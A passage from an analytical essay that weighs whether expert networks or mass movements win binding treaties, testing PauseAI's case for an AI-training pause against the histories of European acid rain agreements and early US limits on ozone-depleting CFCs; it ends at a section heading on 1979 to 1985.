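# Scientists or mass movements: which could bring binding limits on AI, judged by the record of earlier treaties

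## The claim and the terms needed to test it

International treaties limit several dangers that ordinary people cannot see or measure, such as acid rain, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and fallout from nuclear tests. Governments accepted those limits despite some burden on their own industries or armed forces, and scholars disagree about why. Some credit experts, who found the danger, explained it to officials and often drafted the remedy. Others credit social movements, in which many people, mostly not specialists, act together over time to press for a political change.

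The disagreement has practical consequences for campaigners who want binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A binding limit is a legal duty on a state or company to stay under a stated cap or to refrain from an activity, so a company's voluntary promise does not count. Many campaigners want a pause, a halt to the training of more capable general-purpose systems, usually under an international treaty. They cannot spend the same money on both organising voters and briefing ministers, and the record of earlier treaties is the obvious place to look for guidance on which to fund.

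### Two versions of the claim about movements

The strong form of the claim is that treaties on technical dangers came from organised non-experts, with scientists in a supporting role. The weak form is that expert advice fails unless an organised constituency supports it, meaning voters whose concern politicians can see and expect to affect votes. A single treaty that experts and diplomats achieved on their own would refute the strong form as a general rule. The weak form is harder to refute, because after almost any success someone can describe a few worried voters as a constituency.

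It is hard to find anyone who holds the strong form of the claim about technical treaties in general. The historian Lawrence Wittner comes closest. In *The Power of Protest* (2004), he attributes governments' restraint with nuclear weapons to a worldwide grassroots campaign, and he likens a history of that restraint that omits the disarmament movement to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement. But he writes only about nuclear arms, and the movement he describes included many experts. He lists atomic scientists first among the protesters, and the American organisations he names include the Federation of American Scientists and Physicians for Social Responsibility.

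Even for nuclear arms, specialists have disputed the weight Wittner gives to protest. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, an account of a seminar on his later book, reports that two commentators accepted his broad argument but qualified it. David Patterson, a former chief editor of the US government's published diplomatic records, thought the movement was only one of several important influences. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, agreed that officials responded to the movement daily, but recalled that they were also shaping public opinion. Other writers on the movement claim less than Wittner does. The University of Notre Dame (2025) says public pressure in the 1980s created a political climate favourable to arms reduction. The sociologist David Meyer writes that efforts to mobilise non-experts against nuclear weapons worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while".

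A 2024 commentary in Fortune makes the opposite overstatement, that scientists designed the guardrails on twentieth-century technologies. It cites the Pugwash meetings on nuclear weapons and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Asilomar led to research guidelines but no treaty, so it is weak evidence about binding limits between states.

### The weak form, as PauseAI puts it

PauseAI, a campaign organisation that began in 2023, does not hold the strong form either. Its *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists the Montreal Protocol on ozone, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among its precedents, and credits no mass movement with any of them. PauseAI holds the weak form, stated most fully in a mid-2026 fundraising post by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the organisation's chief executive.

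Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, ask the reader to imagine an expert briefing a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk from AI. The briefing is excellent and the member more or less believes it, but she does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, set her against an industry whose investment her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. No constituent has written to her about it. The same briefing would have worked if she had spent the previous six months getting steady signals that voters cared enough to remember the subject at an election. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares her to a fund manager, who keeps clients after a loss only if everybody else lost money too.

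The member is imaginary, but the post cites a real one as confirmation. Its summary says that a member told PauseAI, at a conference in Brussels in February 2026, that she agreed but could not act without public support. Further down, the post names her as Saskia Bricmont and says only that she agreed and asked for more public support, which is a weaker claim. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, written within days of the meeting, presents her as somewhat optimistic that political momentum is building towards a moratorium, and does not mention the request. The evidence is therefore one politician's remark, reported in a stronger and a weaker version by an organisation that was using it to raise money. The mechanism is still plausible, and the history can test it.

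Da Rui and Fournes then set out five conditions for a pause: (1) a public mandate visible enough that signing a treaty helps a leader politically instead of hurting them; (2) enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position; (3) enough political will in several major powers that staying out becomes unattractive; (4) a technical and legal framework ready to put into effect; and (5) the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action before the opportunity passes. They assign conditions 1, 3 and 5 mainly to the movement, and conditions 2 and 4 mostly to policy organisations and credible experts.

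Most of this division is sensible, but assigning condition 3 to the movement needs an argument. Political will in the major powers is what the two schools are trying to explain. A government might acquire it because voters demand action, or because its own advisers have persuaded it that the danger threatens the country. Crediting it to the movement from the start therefore assumes the answer.

PauseAI's wider case rests on a distinction between opinion and organisation. According to its *Theory of Change*, the world already has concerned experts and public support for slowing AI down. One Australian volunteer, commenting under the 2026 post, recalled a politician's staff member claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, although surveys at the time showed widespread worry. Da Rui and Fournes think legislators respond to the number of people who bother to write and the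 likelihood that they will still care at the next election, rather than to the opinions such surveys measure.

Under questioning, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never move without a public constituency. Critics had pointed to a one-off executive ban. He replied that such a ban reflects the incentives of a few powerful people at one moment, and that the next executive can undo it as quickly. His claim covers only measures that are binding, durable and international, and that go against both a powerful industry and a government's wish for supremacy. This narrower claim is much better than the loose one, but a treaty that demands little and has no strong opponents cannot refute it.

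The other concession concerns human cloning. Da Rui and Fournes say that states reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on cloning, without a strong political constituency, and that AI differs because the incentives to press on are much stronger. They do not name the instrument, but PauseAI's page of precedents identifies it as the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, which called on member states to prohibit the practice. The declaration is not binding. According to the same page, about 60 countries have banned cloning fully or partly "without a formal agreement", by national law. Cloning therefore shows that many states may refrain from something without a mass campaign. But it is not an example of experts winning a binding international limit on their own, so the concession weakens the case for the weak form less than it first appears to.

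### Haas's account of experts

The rival school has stated its case more carefully. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, took up the term epistemic community, which other scholars had already used in various senses, and defined it more strictly. Peter Haas means by it a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members have four things in common:

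1. Values: principled beliefs that give them a reason to act, such as a conviction that states ought to protect the natural environment.
2. Causal beliefs: an agreed account of what produces the problem, and of which policies would change the outcome.
3. Standards of evidence: shared criteria for deciding whether a finding is sound.
4. A policy aim: a common set of practices directed at the problem, out of a belief that human welfare will benefit.

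Haas's definition of an epistemic community excludes academic disciplines, whose members share causal beliefs and standards of evidence but need not want the same policy. It also excludes social movements, which share values and a policy aim but, in his scheme, lack an agreed body of causal knowledge. As a practical test, he suggests that if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

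Haas's causal chain runs from uncertainty through interpretation to institutions. Governments face a problem whose workings they do not understand and whose outcome depends partly on what other states do. Guessing rivals' intentions does not explain how the problem works, so officials turn to specialists who can describe the process and the likely results of each course of action. Officials use the specialists' interpretation to work out their own country's interest, which they may not have known beforehand. Members of the network also take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes routine, and cooperation can outlast the circumstances that produced it.

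Haas notes that it often takes a crisis to make officials break from habit and seek expert advice, and that a scientific report can itself be the shock when it makes the news and gets the attention of the public and policymakers together. PauseAI's fifth condition relies on much the same thing, a focusing event that suddenly and visibly draws attention to a danger. But in Haas's account the alarmed officials then ask experts what to do, while in PauseAI's they find that inaction has become politically damaging.

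He also sets limits on his theory. How far states follow expert networks still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states. Where the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the question. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they already want or to have someone to blame if it fails. Showing that scientists took part therefore does not show that they changed the decision.

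### Scientists who campaign and campaigners who draft

Some participants belong to both camps. An advocacy scientist, who reports findings and also publicly demands a policy, can meet all four parts of Haas's definition and still speak at a rally. Laura Reed describes scientists and doctors in the antinuclear movement as "epistemic actors" who used their knowledge and professional standing to campaign. If such a person influences a government, either school can count the case as evidence for its view.

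PauseAI's own scheme has this problem, because it counts the same scientists both as part of the movement and as experts. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the activist Bill Moyer the idea that a lasting movement needs four roles, and they place the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in the one Moyer calls the Citizen. Yet the same three also provide the beginnings of the elite agreement in condition 2, which Da Rui and Fournes assign to experts.

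Professional campaign groups raise the opposite difficulty. They employ lawyers, scientists and lobbyists to press for a policy, with or without a mass membership. Da Rui and Fournes name two in AI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which draft proposals and brief politicians. Haas would probably class such groups as interest groups, since their commitment to a policy need not depend on a consensus about the facts. But they may draft laws, which is experts' work in his theory, and their influence need not depend on mobilizing crowds. Counting them as part of "the movement" would make mass protest look more effective than it was, so they need their own column, as do advocacy scientists.

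### How a treaty acquires limits

Many environmental treaties come in stages. A framework convention sets aims and procedures, and later agreements called protocols usually contain the binding limits. For the ozone layer, the framework was the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the limits came in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. States can sign a framework while they are still arguing about the science or the cost, so signing one is weak evidence of how much they are willing to give up.

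After signing a treaty, a state must still ratify it, or formally consent to be bound, which often requires a vote in the legislature. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but Wittner records that the Senate then rejected ratification. States sometimes respect an unratified treaty, as Ronald Reagan agreed to do with the second strategic arms limitation treaty, but a later president can stop doing so. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it reports that its human rights commissioner has called on states to ratify it. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

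### What would count as evidence

For each treaty, one can ask whether scientists or campaigners acted first. Scientists who published, met and advised ministers before any campaign existed have the better claim to have raised the alarm. Order in time is weak evidence of cause, though, and the two may not act independently. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of protests against several technologies, argued that public mobilisation helps only when it grows out of a scientific consensus and points back to it. A case in which campaigners won limits while experts were still divided would count heavily against that view.

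Another test is whether states with stronger public pressure moved sooner. Haas and his contributors made a parallel comparison for experts, comparing countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not, and the same country at different times. For public pressure, this comparison can easily mislead, because a country with large environmental groups may also have better laboratories, or a domestic industry that loses less from the limit. Governments also try to shape public opinion as well as respond to it. Riveles recalled that Reagan first backed the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles, as a ploy to win over the public, when his administration expected Moscow to refuse. The useful cases are those in which governments had the same scientific advice but faced different pressure at home.

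The remaining question is which stage of treaty-making each group affected: putting the danger on the agenda, winning over reluctant states, writing the limits, or keeping them in force. Credit can differ between stages. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, whose author has joined AI protests, estimates that protest raised the chance of national bans on ozone-depleting chemicals in the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, but the chance of stricter international rules from 1990 by only 1 to 10. These are guesses made after a few hours' reading on each case, but they are useful here because they estimate the effect of protest separately for different stages.

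Haas's theory and PauseAI's can both be right about much of this. Experts may well raise the alarm and set the numerical limits, and voters may well make a limit politically risky to abandon. The theories differ over why a reluctant state, one with a large industry or a military programme to protect, changes its position. The evidence supports Haas if the state moved because its advisers had changed their account of the danger, and PauseAI if the advice stayed the same while the electoral risk rose. Lists of precedents cannot settle this because they include only treaties that succeeded. The record must also include cases where experts agreed or crowds marched and no limit followed.

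## Acid rain, 1967 to 1999

### A newspaper article and a treaty without limits

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, some of which turns into acid in the air and falls far from the chimney. Scientists knew much of this well before any government took an interest. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, and between 1955 and 1963 the ecologist Eville Gorham worked out many of its effects on lakes and soils. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), a history by scientists who worked on the problem, Gorham said his work met a "thundering silence".

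Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, brought acid rain to public attention in October 1967 with an article in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter, in which he accused the nations of Europe of waging an insidious chemical war on one another. His data, which came partly from stations that Swedish researchers had set up to measure plant nutrients in rain, showed that rain and lakes had become markedly more acid within a decade. A few weeks later the Swedish minister of industry raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial states. Odén was close to being an advocacy scientist, and he reached his government without a mass campaign.

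The other OECD members were unimpressed at first because they thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. Göran Persson, the Swedish delegate on the organisation's air pollution committee, changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. The OECD then ran a joint measuring project with 11 countries, coordinated from Norway. It combined inventories of each country's emissions, air and rain samples, and a weather model that traced where the sulphur went.

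The main product was a set of tables that the participants called blame matrices, with a column for each country that emits sulphur and a row for each country that receives it. In a later table, for the year 2000, Norway received about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur, of which about 13,300 came from Britain, 6,400 from Germany and only 3,700 from Norway itself. In 1977 the OECD project concluded that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country.

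Evidence that the pollution crossed borders did not prove that it did serious harm. A large Norwegian research programme from 1972 to 1980 established that acid rain was killing fish but found no corresponding damage to forests. Roll-Hansen (2002), in *Ideological obstacles to scientific advice in politics*, quotes a 1976 memo in which Britain's state electricity board used a dubious calculation to estimate that Norway's demands would cost Britain about £500,000 for every fish saved.

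Diplomacy then produced the agreement that the measurements had not. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and the West had promised to cooperate on the environment, and Moscow wanted a high-level European conference to carry out the promise. Norway and Sweden wanted a treaty on sulphur. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) contains recollections by negotiators, including the Soviet official Valentin Sokolovsky and the Swedish diplomat Lars Björkbom. Sokolovsky says Norway put the proposal forward because Western governments were rejecting Soviet ones, while Moscow secured its allies' support. The Soviet Union also had its own interest in an agreement, since its scientists calculated that far more acid blew in from the west than blew out. Björkbom doubts that environmental concern motivated many of the other governments, and thinks they wanted a harmless subject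 on which East and West could keep talking.

In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. This framework convention committed states to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution, but set no figure or date. The Nordic countries had asked for definite cuts. *Reversing Course*, Sprinz and Wahl's study of German policy, blames British and West German resistance for their absence. Willem Kakebeeke, a Dutch negotiator, adds that Western governments did not trust the East to carry out cuts, and Sokolovsky recalls that East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia did not want firm commitments either. The scientists did secure a permanent place in the treaty for EMEP, a Europe-wide monitoring network that had started work in 1977. Twelve years after Odén's article, experts and friendly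 governments agreed on where the sulphur went but had not secured limits on emissions.

### West Germany changes sides

West Germany resisted even though experts in its ministries knew by the late 1970s that tall chimneys sent pollution long distances and that soils were becoming acid. In surveys since the early 1970s, 80 to 90% of West Germans had also called environmental protection important or very important. The government's policy was to do more research. In 1975, during the slump after the oil shock, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had met business and union leaders, and the unions had agreed to put the economy first.

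Acid rain now appeared to threaten West Germany's own forests. Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had spent years measuring what fell on a forest in the Solling hills. In 1979 he and his colleagues published results suggesting a strong link between sulphur dioxide and dying trees. Ulrich theorised that acid changed the chemistry of the soil and released aluminium, which poisoned the trees. In November 1981 the news magazine Der Spiegel ran a three-part series based largely on Ulrich and the Munich botanist Peter Schütt. In the opening part, *The Forest is Dying*, Ulrich predicted that the first great forests "will die out within the next five years".

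The same article complained that politicians were keeping quiet, as were some anti-nuclear campaigners, who were counting on coal to replace nuclear power. So this alarm was raised by two scientists and a magazine rather than by the existing environmental movement.

In autumn 1982 an official survey by the federal and state governments counted 7.7% of the forest area as damaged. Later surveys classed 10% as medium to seriously ill in 1983 and 17% in 1984. The press often printed a steeper official series, of about 8%, 34% and 50%, which probably also counted slightly damaged trees. Neither series is good evidence of a trend. Surveyors judged trees mainly by how thin their crowns looked, and von Detten (2010), in *Umweltpolitik und Unsicherheit*, points out that they compared them with an ideal tree that had all its needles, which hardly exists in nature. According to Roll-Hansen, surveys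 from different years can be reliably compared only from 1986. Thin crowns were still a great political advantage, because any walker who had seen the photographs could recognize a sick spruce, while an acid lake looks clean.

The West German government changed its position quickly and announced its new view at a ministerial conference in Stockholm in 1982. In 1983, by then under Chancellor Helmut Kohl, it adopted an ordinance on large combustion plants that applied strict sulphur limits to existing power stations as well as new ones. These limits were binding in national law two years before any binding international limit.

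Sprinz and Wahl tried to rank the pressures behind it. They rate the influence of environmental groups as high, since activists climbed chimneys and collected signatures, but note that the media had put the issue on the agenda first. They give a similar rating to Bavaria, a conservative state with badly affected forests, whose ruling party supplied the responsible federal minister. Their top score goes to the Greens, a new party that drew voters from the conservatives as well as the Social Democrats and won its first seats in the federal parliament in early 1983. The order of events matters here. The reversal began before the Greens had any federal seats, so what moved the other parties in 1982 was the prospect of losing votes to them. (Sokolovsky remembers Greens attacking the government in the federal parliament during the talks on the 1979 convention, which cannot be right.)

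This is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim about movements. General sympathy for the environment had existed for a decade with little effect on policy. Policy changed, even in a recession, once people worried about a particular danger and a party could win votes on it. This also poses a problem for Haas's theory, because the government admitted in its 1982 report on the forests that it had no conclusive proof of the cause. But the scientific advice also changed as the electoral risk rose. Before 1979 it mostly concerned Scandinavian fish, and afterwards it concerned German trees. Because the two changes overlapped, no one can fully separate their effects.

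The change was also cheap for West Germany. Sprinz and Wahl cite a model estimate that a 30% cut in sulphur would cost the country about 1.4 billion marks a year, or 0.05% of national income. German firms had already adapted Japanese technology for scrubbing sulphur out of chimney gases and could hope to sell it abroad. None of the country's three largest industries was a major sulphur polluter.

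### Thirty per cent

West Germany had already put binding limits on its own power stations, so it had a reason to want its neighbours and trading partners bound too. At the first meeting of the convention's governing body, in June 1983, it supported a Nordic proposal that every country cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. In March 1984 Canada and nine West European countries committed to this cut in Ottawa and became known as the "30% Club". A larger conference in Munich that June brought in the Soviet Union and several of its allies, and the Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 made the pledge binding. About 20 states signed the protocol (participants give both 19 and 21), but Britain, the United States and Poland did not.

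The 30% figure had little science behind it and no connection to how much pollution lakes or forests could stand. Björkbom says the Nordic countries chose it to get things moving, and he concedes that Britain and the United States were right to object that nothing justified that particular number. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, recalls that a simple calculation persuaded officials over one afternoon and evening in Munich: scrubbers remove 80 to 95% of the sulphur from a power station's smoke, so fitting them everywhere would cut most countries' emissions by about 30%.

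The Soviet public had no say in their government's decision to sign. Björkbom suspects that Moscow saw a chance to divide NATO by appealing to the West Germans who were then protesting against new American missiles. Sokolovsky's explanation is that the Soviet Union was already converting power stations from coal and oil to gas, and expected this to cut sulphur emissions in its European part by at least 43% by 1993. The protocol also let a state cut the sulphur crossing its borders instead of its total emissions, so Moscow did not have to reveal where its industry was. Both motives may have played a part, and neither had much to do with experts or voters.

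### Britain, with the same measurements

Britain had the same blame matrices as West Germany, which listed it as one of the chief culprits. It stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, and public pressure at home was much weaker. Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, tried to spread the German alarm to Britain with a 1984 survey of British trees, which reported dramatic damage and got wide publicity. Within a few years forest experts had discredited the survey, and the group had stopped defending it. Roll-Hansen, citing the political scientist Maarten Hajer, also recounts that in 1985 the environment minister William Waldegrave set up a group on tree health in the hope that the image of a dying tree would help him bring about change inside the government. His position was much like that of PauseAI's imaginary parliamentarian, except that he sought out the public concern himself.

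Britain and Germany differed in more than public pressure, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Their governments received the same scientific advice on how sulphur travels, but not on forests. Leading German specialists warned of damage, while British specialists saw nothing abnormal and told their government so. Britain also lies upwind of most of the countries it polluted, and it had a nationalised coal and power industry to protect. Any of these differences could explain Britain's refusal.

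Later events favour the experts a little more. British and Norwegian scientists jointly studied acid lakes, with funding from the British government and oversight from the two countries' national academies. By Roll-Hansen's account, the study finally convinced ministers that British sulphur was doing the damage. Britain then supported the next sulphur treaty. Another reason for its support, according to Björkbom, is that the government had broken the miners' union and could now deregulate the power industry. Neither Roll-Hansen nor Björkbom attributes Britain's change of position to mass protest.

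### The forests that did not die

Ulrich's five years passed and the great forests were still standing. Between 1982 and 1988 West Germany spent about 250 million marks on some 660 projects to find out what was wrong with the trees, and the researchers concluded that there were many causes. Drought, fungi, insects and sudden frost all thin a tree's crown, and Roll-Hansen reports that a drop in temperature on New Year's Eve 1978 may explain much of the damage that foresters noticed around 1980. Very high concentrations of sulphur dioxide do kill trees, and did so in the mountains between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. But the claim that dilute pollution from far away was destroying forests across the continent did not hold up. Some later studies found that European forests were growing faster than before, mainly because the nitrogen in acid rain fertilises them.

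Roll-Hansen calls the fear greatly exaggerated and thinks the sceptical foresters had the better arguments all along. Von Detten, more cautiously, argues that the forests' survival doesn't show whether the warnings were wrong or the clean-air measures worked. Forest scientists still disagreed about this in 2010. Roll-Hansen seems right about the specific forecast of imminent mass death, because the sulphur cuts of the mid-1980s came too late and were too uneven to have rescued, within five years, forests that were supposedly past saving.

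An exaggerated alarm helped produce a treaty that lasted after the alarm had faded. By 1985 the Kohl government was already telling parliament that forest damage was not increasing rapidly and had several causes, yet nobody seriously tried to undo the agreement. Roll-Hansen argues that there were other good reasons to keep it, because sulphur dioxide also harms lungs, buildings and fish. West German power stations were also already legally required to clean up. A treaty on a substance with no other proven harms, or with a very expensive remedy, would have been far more vulnerable once the fear faded.

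The case also bears on the argument that public mobilisation works only when it rests on scientific consensus. By 1980 experts broadly agreed that sulphur crossed borders and acidified lakes, but this consensus had not led to any binding cuts. The contested claim about dying forests did lead to one. Campaigners may find this encouraging, but von Detten notes that people who doubt the danger of climate change now cite the dying forests as the model of a false environmental alarm.

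### Critical loads

Experts took the lead again in the next round, when governments wanted a better rule than the same percentage cut for everyone. The experts based the new rule on the critical load, the largest amount of a pollutant that can fall on an ecosystem each year without long-term harm. The critical load depends mostly on the soil, because soil over limestone can neutralise much more acid than thin soil over granite.

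An invented example shows the difference it makes. Suppose that three places each receive 20 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year.

| | Granite lakeland | Ordinary forest | Limestone grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur falling now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Critical load | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Excess over the critical load | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Sulphur falling after a flat 30% cut | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sulphur falling after closing 60% of the gap | 11 | 17 | 20 |

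A flat cut of 30% leaves the lakeland with nearly three times the acid it can tolerate, and spends money on grassland that was never in danger. The alternative is to remove the same share of each area's excess. If that share is 60%, the lakeland must lose 9 of its excess of 15, which makes its target 11. The forest needs to lose only 3, and the grassland nothing.

The next step is to decide which countries should cut emissions. Suppose that of every tonne emitted in country X, 200 kilograms land on the lakeland, and of every tonne emitted in country Y, only 50 do. Removing a tonne of emissions costs 500 euros in X and 200 in Y. Keeping one tonne off the lakeland therefore costs 2,500 euros if X cuts and 4,000 if Y cuts, so X should cut first, even though each tonne costs more to remove there. With dozens of countries, thousands of patches of land and costs that climb as each country cuts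 deeper, this calculation needs a computer. RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, became the dominant model. It combined each country's emissions and control costs with EMEP's blame matrices and a map of critical loads, and searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that met a chosen target.

The choice of target remained political. Early runs of the models showed that even the most drastic measures could not bring acid below the critical load everywhere in Europe. Negotiators asked each government to name its own target, but gave up when some never did and others chose targets that threatened to impose heavy costs on their neighbours. A Norwegian delegate then suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere, and the negotiators settled on 60%. The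 final bargaining over the Oslo Protocol of 1994 started from the resulting RAINS scenario, and the protocol set a different sulphur limit for each country. Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors estimate that this saved several billion euros a year compared with a flat cut that protected nature equally well. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 extended the method to four pollutants and several kinds of harm, after more than 30 runs of the model, and set national ceilings for 2010.

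Acid rain policy is a very good example of what Haas describes, experts turning their account of a problem into routine. Hov and Grennfelt, in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*, describe how a Nordic working group supported the workshops that made critical loads usable, and how Nordic researchers sat in on the negotiations as experts. The RAINS modellers published their data and let industry and environmental groups check the model and run their own scenarios. However, few people understood the model in detail, and the modellers worried about becoming a closed group.

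Mass protest had little to do with this. In West Germany, environmental groups' activism peaked in 1983 and 1984. Around 1990, nearly three-quarters of West Germans still called acid rain a very serious problem, so a government that abandoned the effort would have run some risk. The method also remained in use decades after the fear had faded. In December 2025 the convention's modellers were still calculating how far Europe could reduce nitrogen falling above critical loads, according to their task force (TFIAM, 2025).

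### How much sulphur the treaty removed

European emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by 80% or more since their peak between about 1980 and 1990. Every party to the Helsinki Protocol met its 30% reduction target by 1993, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But some countries that had refused to sign made similar cuts, which suggests the protocol was not the main cause.

West Germany had already cut its emissions by more than 30% by 1986, a year before the protocol took legal effect, because of its own ordinance. Germany's published total for 1993, 58% below 1980, includes the former East Germany, where emissions fell after reunification as old plants were closed or modernised. Elsewhere in Eastern Europe, Grennfelt and colleagues report very slow progress in the 1980s, even among countries that had signed, and substantial cuts only after the communist governments and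 much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990. Several Western countries met their targets through nuclear power and gas, which they had planned for other reasons.

Nobody has worked out exactly what share of the emission cuts was due to the treaty. For the first protocol it was probably small, since most signatories promised what they already expected to do. Even under the Oslo Protocol, Germany's target was an 83% cut by 2000, when its government had announced 84% a few months earlier. The treaties probably had more effect on states that were reluctant to cut. But West Germany was spreading its standards through the European Community's directive on large power stations at the same time, so some of the credit for those states' cuts belongs to trade rules and the bargaining power of a large economy.

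### The United States

The United States signed the 1979 convention, and in 1980 it agreed with Canada to negotiate a treaty on acid rain, which was damaging lakes on both sides of the border. Joint technical reports confirmed in 1983 that the problem was serious, and Canadian ministers and scientists lobbied hard for controls. But the United States put its effort into a ten-year research programme, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, and declined to join the Helsinki Protocol. West Germany had also funded research, but it had legislated first. Hans Martin, a science adviser to the Canadian government at the time, thinks American policymakers still needed convincing that controls would work.

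In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year from the 1980 level, about 40%, with a cap on large sources and a market in permits. The cut was deeper than the Helsinki Protocol would have required, and it came from domestic law. Canada got its treaty with the United States in 1991, after Congress had acted.

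## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1992

In the mid-1980s the United States refused to join Europe's protocol on sulphur while urging Europe to accept one on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone. Britain resisted both. The American position on CFCs owed a good deal to a 1978 US ban on their use in most spray cans. Because of the ban, American chemical companies, like West German power stations after 1983, already faced limits that foreign competitors did not.

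CFCs are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They are not flammable or poisonous, and they react with almost nothing in the lower air, so manufacturers used them as refrigerants, solvents and hairspray propellants, and to blow foam. Because they do not break down near the ground, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The product then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Over Antarctica the loss is much faster in spring. According to NOAA (2026), the American oceans and atmosphere agency, a ring of wind traps air cold enough to form clouds, and the cloud particles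 help chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, used laboratory data and calculation to work out how CFCs could destroy ozone, and published the mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone that could be attributed to CFCs. Rowland nevertheless acted as an advocacy scientist, calling publicly for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), Reiner Grundmann reports that many of Rowland's colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. Grundmann also argues that, strictly speaking, no epistemic community on ozone existed yet. There were a few outspoken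 scientists and some disputed model calculations.

Within five months, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a professional campaign group of environmental lawyers and scientists, had used the paper to make a legal demand. In November 1974 it asked a federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, for an immediate ban on spray cans containing CFCs. Americans were buying about 2.2 billion cans of cosmetics and household products a year, or about ten per person. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) describes the evidence then available, including a forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that continued use at the current rate would remove 10% of the ozone layer within 15 years and raise the incidence of skin cancer by 20%. Unlike Ulrich's forecast about German forests, McElroy's cannot be scored,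 because use did not continue at that rate.

Shoppers caused much of the early fall in American aerosol emissions. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council interviewed for BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer*, recalls heavy television and newspaper coverage, after which people moved quickly to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. An Environmental Protection Agency press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), reports that CFC releases from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of two-fifths before federal law required any cut.

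Shoppers probably do not deserve all the credit for the decline of CFC aerosols. On 17 June 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it had already removed CFCs from its production lines, and it explained why in full-page newspaper advertisements. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* presents this as an act of conscience that enraged the rest of the industry, and the company did give up its leading position in the British antiperspirant market. But it also reports that the replacement propellants, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases available and ended up saving the company millions of dollars. Other manufacturers could make the same calculation, and they could also expect regulation. Oregon had passed the first state ban in 1975, to take effect in 1977, and by early 1977 federal regulators had announced that they meant to act. Nobody has separated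 the effect of customers changing their habits from the effect of companies replacing CFCs before customers noticed.

The switch from aerosols to roll-ons helped the regulators a great deal, because it showed politicians that the public took the danger seriously and shrank the business that a ban would hurt. But it was not a social movement, since buying a roll-on did not involve joining a group or asking the government for anything. *Efficacy of AI Activism* therefore seems to give protest too much credit for the national bans, unless changes in shopping count as protest.

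The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) granted NRDC's petition in 1977, more than two years after receiving it, but kept the option of dropping its own proceeding if the EPA acted first. In March 1978 the two agencies and the Food and Drug Administration jointly ordered an end to "non-essential" uses. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most spray cans on 15 October 1978, and manufacturers had to stop filling the cans two months later. Some medical inhalers, aircraft maintenance products and insecticides were exempt. In its press release, the EPA cited studies by the National Academy of Sciences, so by then expert bodies supported what Rowland had been demanding almost alone. The agency expected to decide in 1979 whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but it did not impose such controls until 1988.

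### The lull, 1979 to 1985

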